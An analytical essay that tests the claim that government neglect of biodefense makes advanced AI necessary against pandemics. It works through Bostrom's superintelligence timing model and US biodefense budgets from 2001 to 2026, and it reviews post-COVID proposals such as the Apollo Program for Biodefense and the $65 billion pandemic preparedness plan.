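# Does chronic underinvestment in biodefense show that only AI can protect against pandemics?

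## The claim that only AI can protect against pandemics

Biodefense means preventing, detecting and withstanding outbreaks of disease, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. According to the defense magazine War on the Rocks (2026), the 2022 US National Biodefense Strategy has five goals, which include pandemic preparedness, defense against biological weapons, farm biosecurity and laboratory safety.

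Governments fund much of biodefense, and their spending surges during an outbreak and falls afterward, a pattern that critics call the panic-and-neglect cycle. The treaty that bans biological weapons has a tiny support office and no inspectors. Someone could conclude from this record that humanity will never protect itself by ordinary means and should build an AI that can. The strong form of this view, the necessity claim, is that building advanced AI is worth its risks because no less risky route would protect against pandemics.

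Ordinary means of protection, or non-AI protection, do not depend on building AI more advanced than today's. They include vaccines, stockpiles, disease surveillance, clean air, protective equipment, and treaties. A vaccine that scientists design with existing software counts as non-AI protection.

Much of the record is American, so a few American terms need defining. A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test used against a disease threat. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, or BARDA, is the federal agency that pays to develop and buy these products. The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal government's emergency store of drugs, vaccines and supplies.

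### The argument and its sources

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Severe pandemics, including engineered ones, are a serious danger.
2. Non-AI protection against them would need governments to fund it and agree on it.
3. Decades of neglect show that governments will not do so.
4. Advanced AI could provide the protection.
5. So the risks of building advanced AI are worth taking.

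This is a reconstruction. Its parts are easy to find in print, but no prominent author seems to have put all five together.

The closest match to this claim is in a forum post, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), which opens with a similar argument that it rejects. According to that argument, humanity needs an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work and with aims that people would endorse. Without one, something else may drive humanity extinct, most likely synthetic biology, so the world should hurry. The argument does not mention government neglect. A reader's comment below the post does, saying that COVID-19 should have led to major investment in measures such as air filtering and monitoring sewage for new pathogens, but mostly did not. However, nobody on the page concludes from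 this neglect that superintelligence is necessary.

In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis doubted that people would "get collective action together quick enough" on climate change and compared AI to the cavalry. He also hoped that AI would cure diseases and called it a moral duty for DeepMind to help with biosecurity, but he did not claim that pandemic defense is hopeless without AI.

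Two essays come close to making this argument. *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, a response to the open letter that asked for a six-month halt to the largest AI projects, holds that forgoing advanced AI is the greater existential risk, and lists pandemics and bioterrorism among the dangers. *AI as an Existential Opportunity* complains that people have known about pandemics for centuries and still failed to prepare, though its author does not think a pandemic could cause extinction. The argument is therefore not a straw man, but anyone defending it has to supply the missing steps, and several of its words have more than one meaning.

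### Two levels of protection

Pandemics are clearly dangerous. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* puts the toll of COVID-19 at about 27 million deaths between 2019 and 2024, compared with about 15 million for the First World War. Biologists can imagine pandemics much worse than COVID-19. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt points out that the COVID-19 virus kills under 1% of the people it infects, and asks what would happen if that rate were 10, 20 or 50 times higher.

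Nobody knows how likely a pandemic is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The most widely circulated estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that he puts the chance this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. These are one careful person's judgments. *Exaggerating the Risks (Part 13)*, from a series skeptical of such estimates, cites the bubonic plagues as grounds for reassurance. They killed 25 to 50 percent of people in the regions they struck without bringing down civilization across the continent.

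History is a poor guide to engineered pathogens, though, because the obstacles to making them keep changing. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the need for laboratories, trained staff and specialized equipment still hinders misuse, but these barriers are weakening. The danger is also not limited to terrorism. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to COVID-19 and has since founded a company to detect biological threats, told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that the most worrying scenario is an accidental release from a deliberate weapons program.

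"Protection against pandemics" can mean limiting an outbreak like COVID-19 or surviving a far worse engineered pathogen. In the first case, partial success counts, since a vaccine that arrives three months sooner saves many lives. In the second, the pathogen would spread as easily as COVID-19, kill a large share of those it infects, and perhaps be designed to get past existing defenses. War on the Rocks warns that adversaries can now use computers to design threats that evade surveillance systems and defeat stockpiled treatments. Pathogen-agnostic measures are attractive against such a threat because they work against any disease agent, without anyone knowing in advance which will appear. A good mask is one such measure, unlike a vaccine against a single virus.

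Evidence from one level of severity does not always apply to the other. A program that worked well against a virus of 1% lethality might be far too slow against a much deadlier one. Likewise, a government's failure to prepare for the next COVID-19 is weak evidence about whether anything could stop a virus fifty times deadlier. The claim that only AI can protect against pandemics is much more plausible at the severe level, where ordinary defenses might not be enough, but most of the record comes from milder events.

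### Three meanings of "unachievable"

The premise that governments must pay is mostly right. There is little private money because the business case needs another pandemic to work, as *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay on the biosecurity field, points out. The start-ups it mentions have raised $30 million, $15 million and $4 million. Such sums can pay for software that screens DNA orders, but not for keeping vaccine factories idle and ready for a decade.

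Then comes the step from "governments have not done it" to "it cannot be done", and there the word "unachievable" hides three claims.

Protection might be *technically impossible*. No known method would work, whatever anyone spent.

It might be *politically out of reach*. The method exists, and governments will not fund it or agree to it.

Or it might be *not achievable in time*. Governments would get there eventually, after the pathogen does.

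Chronic underinvestment in biodefense is evidence about politics. It is almost no evidence about what is technically possible, because measures that were never funded have not been shown to fail. The political obstacles also vary enormously. An arms treaty with inspections needs the consent of rival states, while a stockpile of masks needs only funding from one government.

Timing is harder to assess because nobody knows when a dangerous pathogen will become easy to make, when ordinary defenses would be ready, or when a protective superintelligence would be. In his remark about climate, Hassabis combines politics and timing, as people usually do, but they have different implications for the claim that only AI can protect against pandemics. If the problem is a lack of time, faster funding is an alternative to AI. A defender of the claim who blames a lack of political will has to explain why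 no scare, change of government or drop in price would ever strengthen it.

### AI as a tool and AI as a rescuer

AI-based defense also comes in two versions, and only one of them gives the necessity claim what it needs.

In the modest version of the claim, AI is a tool for human defenders. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes giving vetted laboratories, agencies and companies access to biological AI models so that they can develop countermeasures faster and notice outbreaks earlier. OpenAI writes that it does not see biodefense as "a technology problem alone" and that success also depends on manufacturing capacity, public-health institutions and international cooperation, among other things. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) likewise asks for AI tools that could trace a pathogen to its laboratory of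 origin, alongside closer screening of the companies that make DNA to order. An article in Lawfare goes further and calls AI models that generate new proteins "indispensable for rapid response". Those models would still not be enough on their own, because somebody has to manufacture the proteins and get them into people.

In the ambitious version of the claim, a future superintelligence would invent countermeasures, plan their production and perhaps watch for people who want to release a pathogen. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that such a system could remove the danger only by taking control of the world, and that AI built before it would increase the danger.

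Only the superintelligence version of the claim clearly calls for building riskier systems than those that exist. The distinction is somewhat less clear in practice, because better general models also make better tools, and a company can cite the tools as a reason to continue development. But the claim that only AI can protect against pandemics has to rest on superintelligence, because the tool version conflicts with the premise that governments neglect biodefense. AI tools depend on health agencies, budgets and factories, which would be inadequate if governments never funded biodefense. If governments would fund it once the tools were good enough, the premise about neglect is too strong.

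### What Bostrom's paper adds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed case for accepting the risks of superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Bostrom writes that an aligned superintelligence could "counter new bioweapons or other emerging dangers". He adds that a world that forgoes superintelligence stays exposed to a level of existential risk that "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies arrive.

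An interview remark in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* gives the reasoning behind the second passage. Bostrom would like AI to come before any radical revolution in biotechnology. If the biotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it, and then perhaps advanced nanotechnology, without AI's help. This argument is about the best order of inventions and does not depend on whether Congress funds vaccines.

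Readers of the paper tend to remember one number: in its simplest model, launching superintelligence is worthwhile for people now alive even at a 97% risk of killing everyone. The derivation is short. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everybody. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left, roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom supposes, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Launching lengthens expected life if

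(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The whole gain of 1,360 years of life comes from stopping aging, and none of it from biodefense. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative partly because it leaves out how superintelligence could also reduce deaths from infectious disease. If the gain were 20 years, the same inequality would put the threshold at 33%.

Bostrom does not work out how much AI risk biodefense alone would justify, but the formula allows a rough estimate. Suppose that superintelligence did nothing except remove Ord's 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and that the catastrophe would kill everyone. Spread over a century, that risk is about 0.034% a year, out of a total death rate in Bostrom's model of 2.5% a year. Removing it would raise life expectancy from 40 years to about 40.5, which would make an AI risk of about 1.4%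 tolerable. Also preventing a pandemic the size of COVID-19 every ten years would roughly double the tolerable risk. Ord estimates the existential risk from AI this century at 10%.

This calculation is rough. It spreads the risk evenly over the century, and a much higher estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics would change the answer. Like Bostrom's model, it counts only people now alive. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would instead compare 1 in 30 with 1 in 10, which also does not support the claim that AI is necessary.

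*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its author guesses that each year of delay lets safety researchers reduce the risk from AI by about one percentage point. Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, and natural pandemics add about the same, so neither is a reason to hurry toward superintelligence. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers together pose a risk of about 8% over the century, close to the 10% for AI, which is high enough to make a real case for building superintelligence first. The paper still doesn't recommend speeding up AI, because that would also leave less time to make it safe. It favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which largely amounts to protection without AI.

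Bostrom also qualifies his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons, which he treats as a reason to keep any late pause short. Large medical gains without advanced AI, however, would make a longer wait sensible. He concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note on the forum version, he adds that the paper sets aside how to minimize existential risk, and that other important factors would matter to an overall judgment. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances.

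### What to ask of each case

Bostrom's paper supports the premise that AI could help but does not address the premise about neglect. Only the history of actual programs and treaties can test that premise. This requires identifying what blocked or enabled protection in each case and asking whether AI would remove the obstacle, because the number of failures alone would not settle much.

Whether AI could have prevented a past failure depends on what caused it. If a vaccine never appeared because nobody knew how to make it, a more capable AI might well have helped. If the vaccine worked but a legislature let the funding lapse, a better design wouldn't have solved the problem, unless AI made protection so cheap that hardly anyone had to vote for it, or acted without asking for votes at all. A state that refuses inspectors can also refuse any software they carry. The causes of successes matter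 too. If a program worked because of a once-in-a-century scare, the case for pessimism about governments mostly stands. But if it worked because of a contract that any finance ministry could copy, it was wrong to call such protection "politically out of reach".

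## US biodefense funding from the 2001 anthrax letters to 2026

The United States is a useful first case because its budgets are public and it has had five biological scares since 2001. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, is among the critics who speak of "panic and neglect," according to Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020). The World Bank also used the phrase in a 2017 report that Think Global Health quotes.

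American spending after 2001 fits that description badly. It went up and mostly stayed up. The later crises fit better, though not perfectly. (US fiscal years start in October and take the name of the calendar year in which they end, so fiscal 2002 began in October 2001.)

### Anthrax, BioShield and BARDA

Federal agencies had about $1.3 billion to prevent and defend against biological attacks in fiscal 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). In autumn 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators, killing five people. Funding rose to $5.0 billion in fiscal 2002. Most of the increase went to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose funding grew from $324 million to $3.0 billion. State and local laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and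 arranged to be available around the clock, but the surge in laboratory spending was brief, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories.

Drugs for anthrax or smallpox have almost no buyers besides the government, and a company that spends ten years developing one needs to know that the government will still have money to buy it. Congress tried to solve this in 2004 with Project BioShield, which set the purchase money aside in advance. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, report that agencies received the $5.6 billion reserve in three parts, for use over ten years: $885 million in fiscal 2004, $2.5 billion in 2005 and $2.2 billion in 2009. These lump sums make the budget look more erratic than it was. The 2005 total of $9.5 billion, for example, drops to $7.0 billion without BioShield.

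In 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which led to the creation of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. The pipeline from those years still exists. The National Institutes of Health pays for early research, and BARDA takes promising candidates through late clinical trials and helps companies scale up manufacturing. BioShield buys the first doses, and the Strategic National Stockpile is supposed to take over the buying after approval.

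BioShield had added 11 new products to the stockpile by 2014, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, which notes that people still argue about how successful the project was. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS agency that includes both BARDA and the stockpile, counts 110 Food and Drug Administration approvals, licenses and clearances for BARDA-supported products in its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), up from 86 in January 2024.

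After the surge, biodefense funding settled at $6.2 billion in fiscal 2007 by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's count, more than four times the level before the attacks. Sell and Watson, who count only civilian programs and exclude BioShield, found between $5.5 billion and $6.0 billion every year from 2006 to 2013. So the anthrax attacks, which killed five people, permanently raised baseline funding. No later crisis has had a comparable effect, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed more than a million Americans.

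That floor was flat in dollars, so inflation slowly reduced its real value. Sell and Watson's count is also generous. Only 12% of the fiscal 2014 request was for programs concerned solely with deliberate attacks on civilians, and the rest also served purposes such as basic research on infectious disease and hospital readiness. This overlap is mostly an advantage for pandemic defense, since hospitals need the same spare beds whether a virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

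### H1N1, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19

Congress paid for most of the response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic with a supplemental appropriation, a spending law on top of the annual budget. Regular biodefense funding barely grew, from $5.5 billion in the year before the pandemic to $5.7 billion in the year after it, by Sell and Watson's count, again without BioShield. That count also excludes money meant only for pandemic influenza, so flu programs may have made a lasting gain that it doesn't include.

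In 2014, Congress passed $5.4 billion in emergency funding for the West African Ebola epidemic, according to a Newsday opinion article by Matthew Burnett, a former UN communications specialist. Some of the money sustained a UN program Burnett had worked on, which looked for dangerous viruses in wildlife and livestock. The program's funding ran out shortly before COVID-19.

International donors gave $5.9 billion in 2013, $7.3 billion in 2015 and $7.0 billion in 2017 for health work that benefits many countries at once, such as vaccine research and outbreak preparedness, according to research published by Brookings. More than three-quarters of the increase remained two years later, which is less bleak than the researchers' interpretation of panic followed by neglect. Their interpretation better fits this work's share of all health aid, which rose from 23% in 2013 to 29% in 2015, then fell to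 24% in 2017.

HHS officials told GAO that in 2016 they needed time to find money for the initial Zika response and eventually took some from another program (*Public Health Preparedness*, 2023). The department had had a Public Health Emergency Fund for such situations since 1983, but GAO found in 2023 that Congress had put no money in it for more than 25 years. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated that all federal health security programs, including those for chemical and nuclear threats, would receive $12.9 billion in fiscal 2017, almost $800 million less than in fiscal 2016.

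Congress fixed part of the problem in 2018 by creating a second reserve, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can use in the first days of an outbreak. It put in $50 million the following year, another $600 million after COVID-19 arrived, and then between $10 million and $35 million a year. By May 2023, CDC had used $211 million for COVID-19, Ebola and mpox, and had about $560 million left. The sum is small, but officials noticed a failure and Congress corrected it within two years.

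COVID-19 brought by far the biggest increase in funding. Four laws in the spring of 2020 gave HHS $248 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview *COVID-19*. The department's main preparedness account had held $2.6 billion in fiscal 2019, according to *PHSSEF Operating Plan 2019*. Much of the new money was relief for hospitals and other providers, and some paid for Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program. In 2022 the White House asked for another $18.3 billion for HHS, partly for vaccines that would work against future coronavirus variants, the Congressional Research Service reported. An early version of that year's spending bill included COVID-19 money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022), but the law Congress passed did not.

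ASPR's regular funding was $3.7 billion in fiscal 2026, according to its operating plan (ASPR 2026). This is about 40% more than the preparedness account held in 2019, but the two totals do not cover exactly the same offices, and inflation accounts for much of the rise. CDC's core budget was $9.2 billion, 0.2% less than the year before (Congressional Research Service 2026).

The counts below cover different things, so the comparison works along each row and not down the columns.

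| Crisis | What the count covers | Before | After | Did the floor rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax, 2001 | Federal spending against biological weapons | $1.3 billion (2001) | $6.2 billion (2007) | Yes, more than fourfold |
| H1N1, 2009 | Civilian biodefense without BioShield or flu-only money | $5.5 billion (2008) | $5.7 billion (2010) | Barely |
| Ebola, 2014 | Donors' spending on shared global health needs | $5.9 billion (2013) | $7.0 billion (2017) | Partly |
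| Zika, 2016 | All US health security | About $13.7 billion (2016) | $12.9 billion (2017, estimate) | No |
| COVID-19, 2020 | HHS preparedness | $2.6 billion (2019) | $3.7 billion (2026) | Somewhat, before inflation |

### Why the money goes away

Budget rules are part of the explanation. In the regular budget, preparedness competes every year with medical research, schools and everything else in the same bill. In an emergency, Congress can provide money quickly without taking it from other programs. It designated all $248 billion of the HHS money in spring 2020 as emergency spending. But emergency money expires, and negotiators start the next year's budget from the regular level. A county that hired ten disease investigators with an emergency grant must then find their salaries somewhere else or lose them. By fiscal 2026, Congress was providing essentially no emergency money through the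 bill that funds HHS, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Preparedness struggles to win annual funding partly because an outbreak that never happened leaves no visible result. Juan Lubroth, formerly the UN's chief veterinary officer, told Burnett, "If you prevented it, you can't show the result." Participants in the *Southeast Asia Strategic Multilateral Dialogue on Biosecurity* said a program can even lose its funding because it worked, since officials conclude that the threat has gone.

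Overpreparation, by contrast, is easy to see. Roselyne Bachelot was France's health minister when H1N1 appeared in 2009. According to Burnett, she ordered 1.7 billion face masks and millions of vaccine doses, but the pandemic was mild, and France used only a fraction of the supplies and threw the rest away. Critics remembered her for wasting public money. Burnett calls this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person could have known at the time. A homeowner whose house never burns down has not wasted the insurance premium. Similarly, the mildness of the pandemic does not settle whether 1.7 billion masks was the right number. Any health minister watching would have learned that buying too much could hurt their reputation, while buying too little would hurt it only if a pandemic came before they left office.

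### What voters reward

The best evidence on voters concerns floods, storms and fires. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether Americans reward a president's party for spending on disaster relief and for spending on preparation. They collected election results, federal spending and disaster damage for the country's roughly 3,100 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. To estimate the link between the federal money a county received and the change in its vote, they compared each county with itself over time and removed the effects of anything that affected the whole country in a given election, such as the state of the economy. They also accounted for each county's previous vote and disaster damage.

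Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote in a county, at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. They found no detectable gain from preparedness spending. Federal spending followed these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

That would be harmless if preparation did little good. To check, Healy and Malhotra compared damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the two previous election cycles. A 1% increase in spending went with a 0.105% fall in damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so each additional dollar prevented about

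(0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

of damage in a single cycle. Flood defenses last longer than four years. Allowing for 4% annual interest and for projects wearing out at 6% a year, Healy and Malhotra put the full value of a dollar of preparation at about $15. This is an average, and they point out that the next dollar would probably buy less, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

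The data gave little support to the obvious explanation, that voters are impatient. Spending in the year before an election affected votes no more than earlier spending, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term. Voters rewarded relief that went to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward it in that form.

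If the same holds for disease, ventilation, surveillance and empty hospital beds are at a disadvantage because their benefits are collective. Extending the findings from floods to pandemics is a guess, but a reasonable one. Healy and Malhotra thought their findings were relevant to preventive medicine. They also listed exceptions. After September 11, the government spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger can see. After Hurricane Katrina, 64% of Californians voted for a $4.1 billion flood-control measure, though most of them would never benefit from it directly.

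Public concern fades after a disaster, as it did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection their top concern. The wording of the two surveys differed, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

One program may have avoided the problem. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in deciding how to spend them. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the program in 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle, where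 the program's earlier work got some of the credit for limiting the damage.

A later study in the journal *Political Behavior* also gives some reason for hope. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), opposition to preparedness spending came less from never having lived through a disaster than from not knowing how preparation compares with relief. Politicians can inform voters about this without waiting for the next catastrophe. Voters still reward preparation too little, which is a serious problem, but that doesn't mean they will never allow it.

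### Funding and staffing in 2026

In July 2026 ASPR published a five-year estimate of what the country needs to spend on medical countermeasures. The law requires an update by March 15 each year, but the previous one came out in March 2024. The new estimate totals $53.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to 2029 across ASPR, NIH, CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (some news reports gave $53.3 billion). If funding stayed flat, the same agencies would get $20.0 billion.

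BARDA accounts for most of the gap. ASPR estimates that BARDA needs $13.7 billion in fiscal 2027 alone, against $1.8 billion in 2026. The $1.8 billion is the President's proposal for 2026, which combines BARDA's own research money, BioShield and pandemic influenza. Congress enacted $2.2 billion for the same three items. It also provided $1 billion for the stockpile, for which the President had proposed $750 million. Using the enacted figures for both lines would shrink the three-year gap by only about $2 billion. The difference still matters for the argument about political will, because it shows that Congress refused to make cuts in a year with no pandemic at home.

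The same contest is under way for fiscal 2027. In ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), the administration requests $3.3 billion for the agency, about $356 million less than in 2026. BARDA's research would lose $290 million and BioShield $125 million, and the Hospital Preparedness Program, which received $240 million in 2026, would end. The request would add $325 million to a budget line for maintaining a reserve of ingredients for essential medicines. Within four months of this request, ASPR also published an estimate that it needs several times more money. The two are consistent because the request has to fit the President's priorities, while the estimate deliberately ignores everything else the government might want to buy. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*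 recommends $209.9 billion in base discretionary funding for the whole 2027 bill, of which biodefense is a small part.

Another dispute concerns who controls money that Congress has already granted. *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*, a news brief from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, describes an agreement between NIH and the Defense Department that is not yet final. It would let military biodefense programs draw on the budget of the NIH institute for infectious diseases for ten years. Representative Rosa DeLauro, who discovered the agreement, called it an attempt to siphon off research funds. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, replied that the institute would lead the work and that all of it would serve public health. The agreement would not necessarily reduce total US biodefense spending, but it could change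 which diseases the money goes to, and Congress would have had little say.

Staffing has fallen further than budgets have. In 2017 Watson and Watson recommended a dedicated White House leader for health security, partly because nobody in government was adding up what it spent. In 2022 Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which grew to more than 20 people. The second Trump administration inherited six of them, and all six had left by the end of June 2025, even though the law required the office to exist, according to Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. Gerald Parker, who ran a separate biosecurity team at the National Security Council, resigned that July. Nikki Romanik, who wrote the Think Global Health article, had helped lead the office and is not a neutral source, but in September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *How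 the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* was still urging the President to restore the White House's capacity.

### Is "underinvestment" the right word?

The United States spends several billion dollars a year on biodefense. The complaint of underinvestment could mean that the funding is too unsteady, goes to the wrong things, or is too small.

The phrase "panic and neglect" somewhat exaggerates how unsteady funding has been for the core American programs. Outside BioShield, civilian biodefense funding varied by only about 10% between 2006 and 2013. Funding swung most for emergency grants, virus surveillance abroad and local laboratories. Interruptions also do the most harm there, since a laboratory that loses its trained staff cannot hire them back in the first week of an outbreak.

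Allocation looks like the bigger fault, because countermeasures and research were funded fairly well but the people who would have to use them in an emergency were not. By the fiscal 2014 request, grants for state and local preparedness were 30% below their 2002 level. The hospital program's budget shrank steadily from 2003 to 2018, while NIH's spending on prevention grew over roughly the same period (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020, *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*). Less than 2% of the funding to counter biological weapons between 2001 and 2008 went to stopping anyone from acquiring or using them. Such choices can do damage at any level of funding, as HHS showed when it cancelled mRNA vaccine projects in 2025. Some of what protects people, such as trust in government, is also hard to buy. Think Global Health cites comparisons between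 countries in which trust in government was more closely tied to COVID-19 infections and vaccination, while standard measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, did not meaningfully predict how countries fared.

The agencies' own estimate of the total deserves some suspicion. They would receive the money, they did not have to weigh it against anything else, and it is doubtful that BARDA could spend six or seven times its current budget well within a year. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations also complained that the document contains no cohesive plan. But half the estimate for 2027 to 2029 would still be about $27 billion, well above what flat funding would provide.

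A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Think Global Health cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If such a pandemic came only once a century, the average cost would be $160 billion a year. Meeting the agencies' estimate in full would cost about $11 billion a year more than flat funding, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by 7%. Nobody knows whether it would, and the research on trust is a reason for caution, but a 7% reduction is a modest target for vaccines that arrive sooner.

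Total US biodefense funding is probably too low, and the way it is allocated makes the problem worse. But that isn't enough to show that only AI can protect against pandemics. After 2001 Congress created a reserve fund, a development agency and a spending floor that lasted, and in 2026 it rejected cuts the President had requested, so the premise that governments will not pay for biodefense is false. More accurately, they fund less than their own experts recommend, and neglect maintenance and delivery in particular.

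ASPR expects up to 13 products from BARDA's pipeline to need a place in the stockpile by fiscal 2029, and it warns that the stockpile's budget has not kept up. Products with no commercial market may disappear, and the public money spent developing them would be lost. More advanced AI would do little about this, because scientists have already solved the technical problem in those cases. Any additional product that AI designed would also need money from the stockpile's budget.

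## Large programs proposed after COVID-19 and what became of them

Biodefense budgets usually change in small steps. In 2021, two American plans proposed enough funding, over enough years, to make the next pandemic preventable, but Congress funded neither as proposed. The reason matters as much as the outcome, because a program that lawmakers reject as unworkable casts more doubt on non-AI protection than one they never got around to.

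### The Apollo Program for Biodefense

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel made up mainly of former officials and members of Congress, published *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* in January 2021, when COVID-19 had killed more than 400,000 Americans. The Commission estimated that even the most ambitious version of the program would cost about $10 billion a year. It wrote that the program, together with reforms it had recommended in 2015, would "effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030."

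The money would go to 15 technologies, which the Commission chose with advice from more than 125 experts. Several concern vaccines and drugs. Almost all the new viruses that scientists find in people belong to about 25 known families, and work on one virus often also applies to others in its family. The program would therefore develop a vaccine against at least one "prototype" virus in each family. It would also take drugs that work against several kinds of virus through early safety trials before any outbreak. Remdesivir, for example, could go quickly into late-stage trials against COVID-19 because researchers had already tested its safety in people during work on Ebola.

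The Commission favored platform technologies such as mRNA to make these products quickly, since a factory can switch to a new vaccine by changing little more than the genetic sequence. Skin patches and nasal sprays would let people vaccinate themselves with products sent by mail.

Other technologies on the list would detect outbreaks. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Cheap home tests would let people check whether they were infected, and wearable sensors might detect signs of infection before symptoms began. The rest of the list includes a national forecasting center, better protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, laboratory safety and tools to deter attackers.

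The Commission wrote that ending pandemics is more achievable today than landing on the Moon was in 1961. That is hard to believe, because pathogens mutate while researchers develop defenses against them, and decades of work on HIV have not produced a vaccine. Some of the 15 technologies already existed and needed only wider use, but others were still prototypes, so the 2030 date is best read as an ambition.

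The request for multi-year funding was less glamorous but probably as important. Agencies that know their budget several years ahead can sign contracts for products that take years to develop, and the Commission expected this to break the cycle of panic and neglect. In April 2022 it published a follow-up, *The Athena Agenda*, which assigned responsibility for each task to particular parts of the government. By then the Commission was promising an end to pandemics "within a decade," which moved the target date to about 2032.

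### The $65 billion plan

The Biden White House's plan, *American Pandemic Preparedness* (September 2021), made the same comparison with the Apollo missions and listed many of the same technologies. It asked for $65.3 billion on top of existing budgets over seven to ten years, or $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year.

Its best-known target was to design a vaccine against any human virus, test it and complete regulatory review within 100 days of recognizing the threat. Enough doses for the whole US population were to be ready by day 130, and enough for the world by day 200. Designing and testing the COVID-19 vaccines took 314 days, the fastest on record. A 100-day vaccine would have been ready in May 2020.

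Vaccine design took up little of those 314 days. Scientists could do it within days of seeing the COVID-19 virus's genetic code because they had learned from nearly 20 years of research on related coronaviruses which protein to target and how to stabilize it. Most of the 26 virus families that infect people (the White House's count, one more than the Commission's) are less well understood or harder to control. The plan would pay for similar groundwork on all 26 families.

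Testing is harder to speed up. In a standard trial, some volunteers get the vaccine and others a placebo, and researchers wait until enough of them have caught the disease to compare the groups. The White House proposed permanent networks of trial sites that could enroll far more volunteers at once, so that infections would accumulate sooner. For an extremely dangerous virus, regulators might have to accept signs of immunity in the blood instead of direct proof of protection. Slow testing also limited what AI could have done in 2020, when better vaccine design would have saved days, not months. Better design might save much more time for a poorly understood virus family.

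Pfizer and BioNTech's five factories would have needed about three years to make 20 billion doses. If each dose required a tenth of the material, the same factories could finish in about 3.6 months. The plan would therefore pay for research into stronger vaccines that work at lower doses. Under the plan, factories would make other vaccines, and perhaps cancer treatments, in normal times rather than sit idle until a pandemic.

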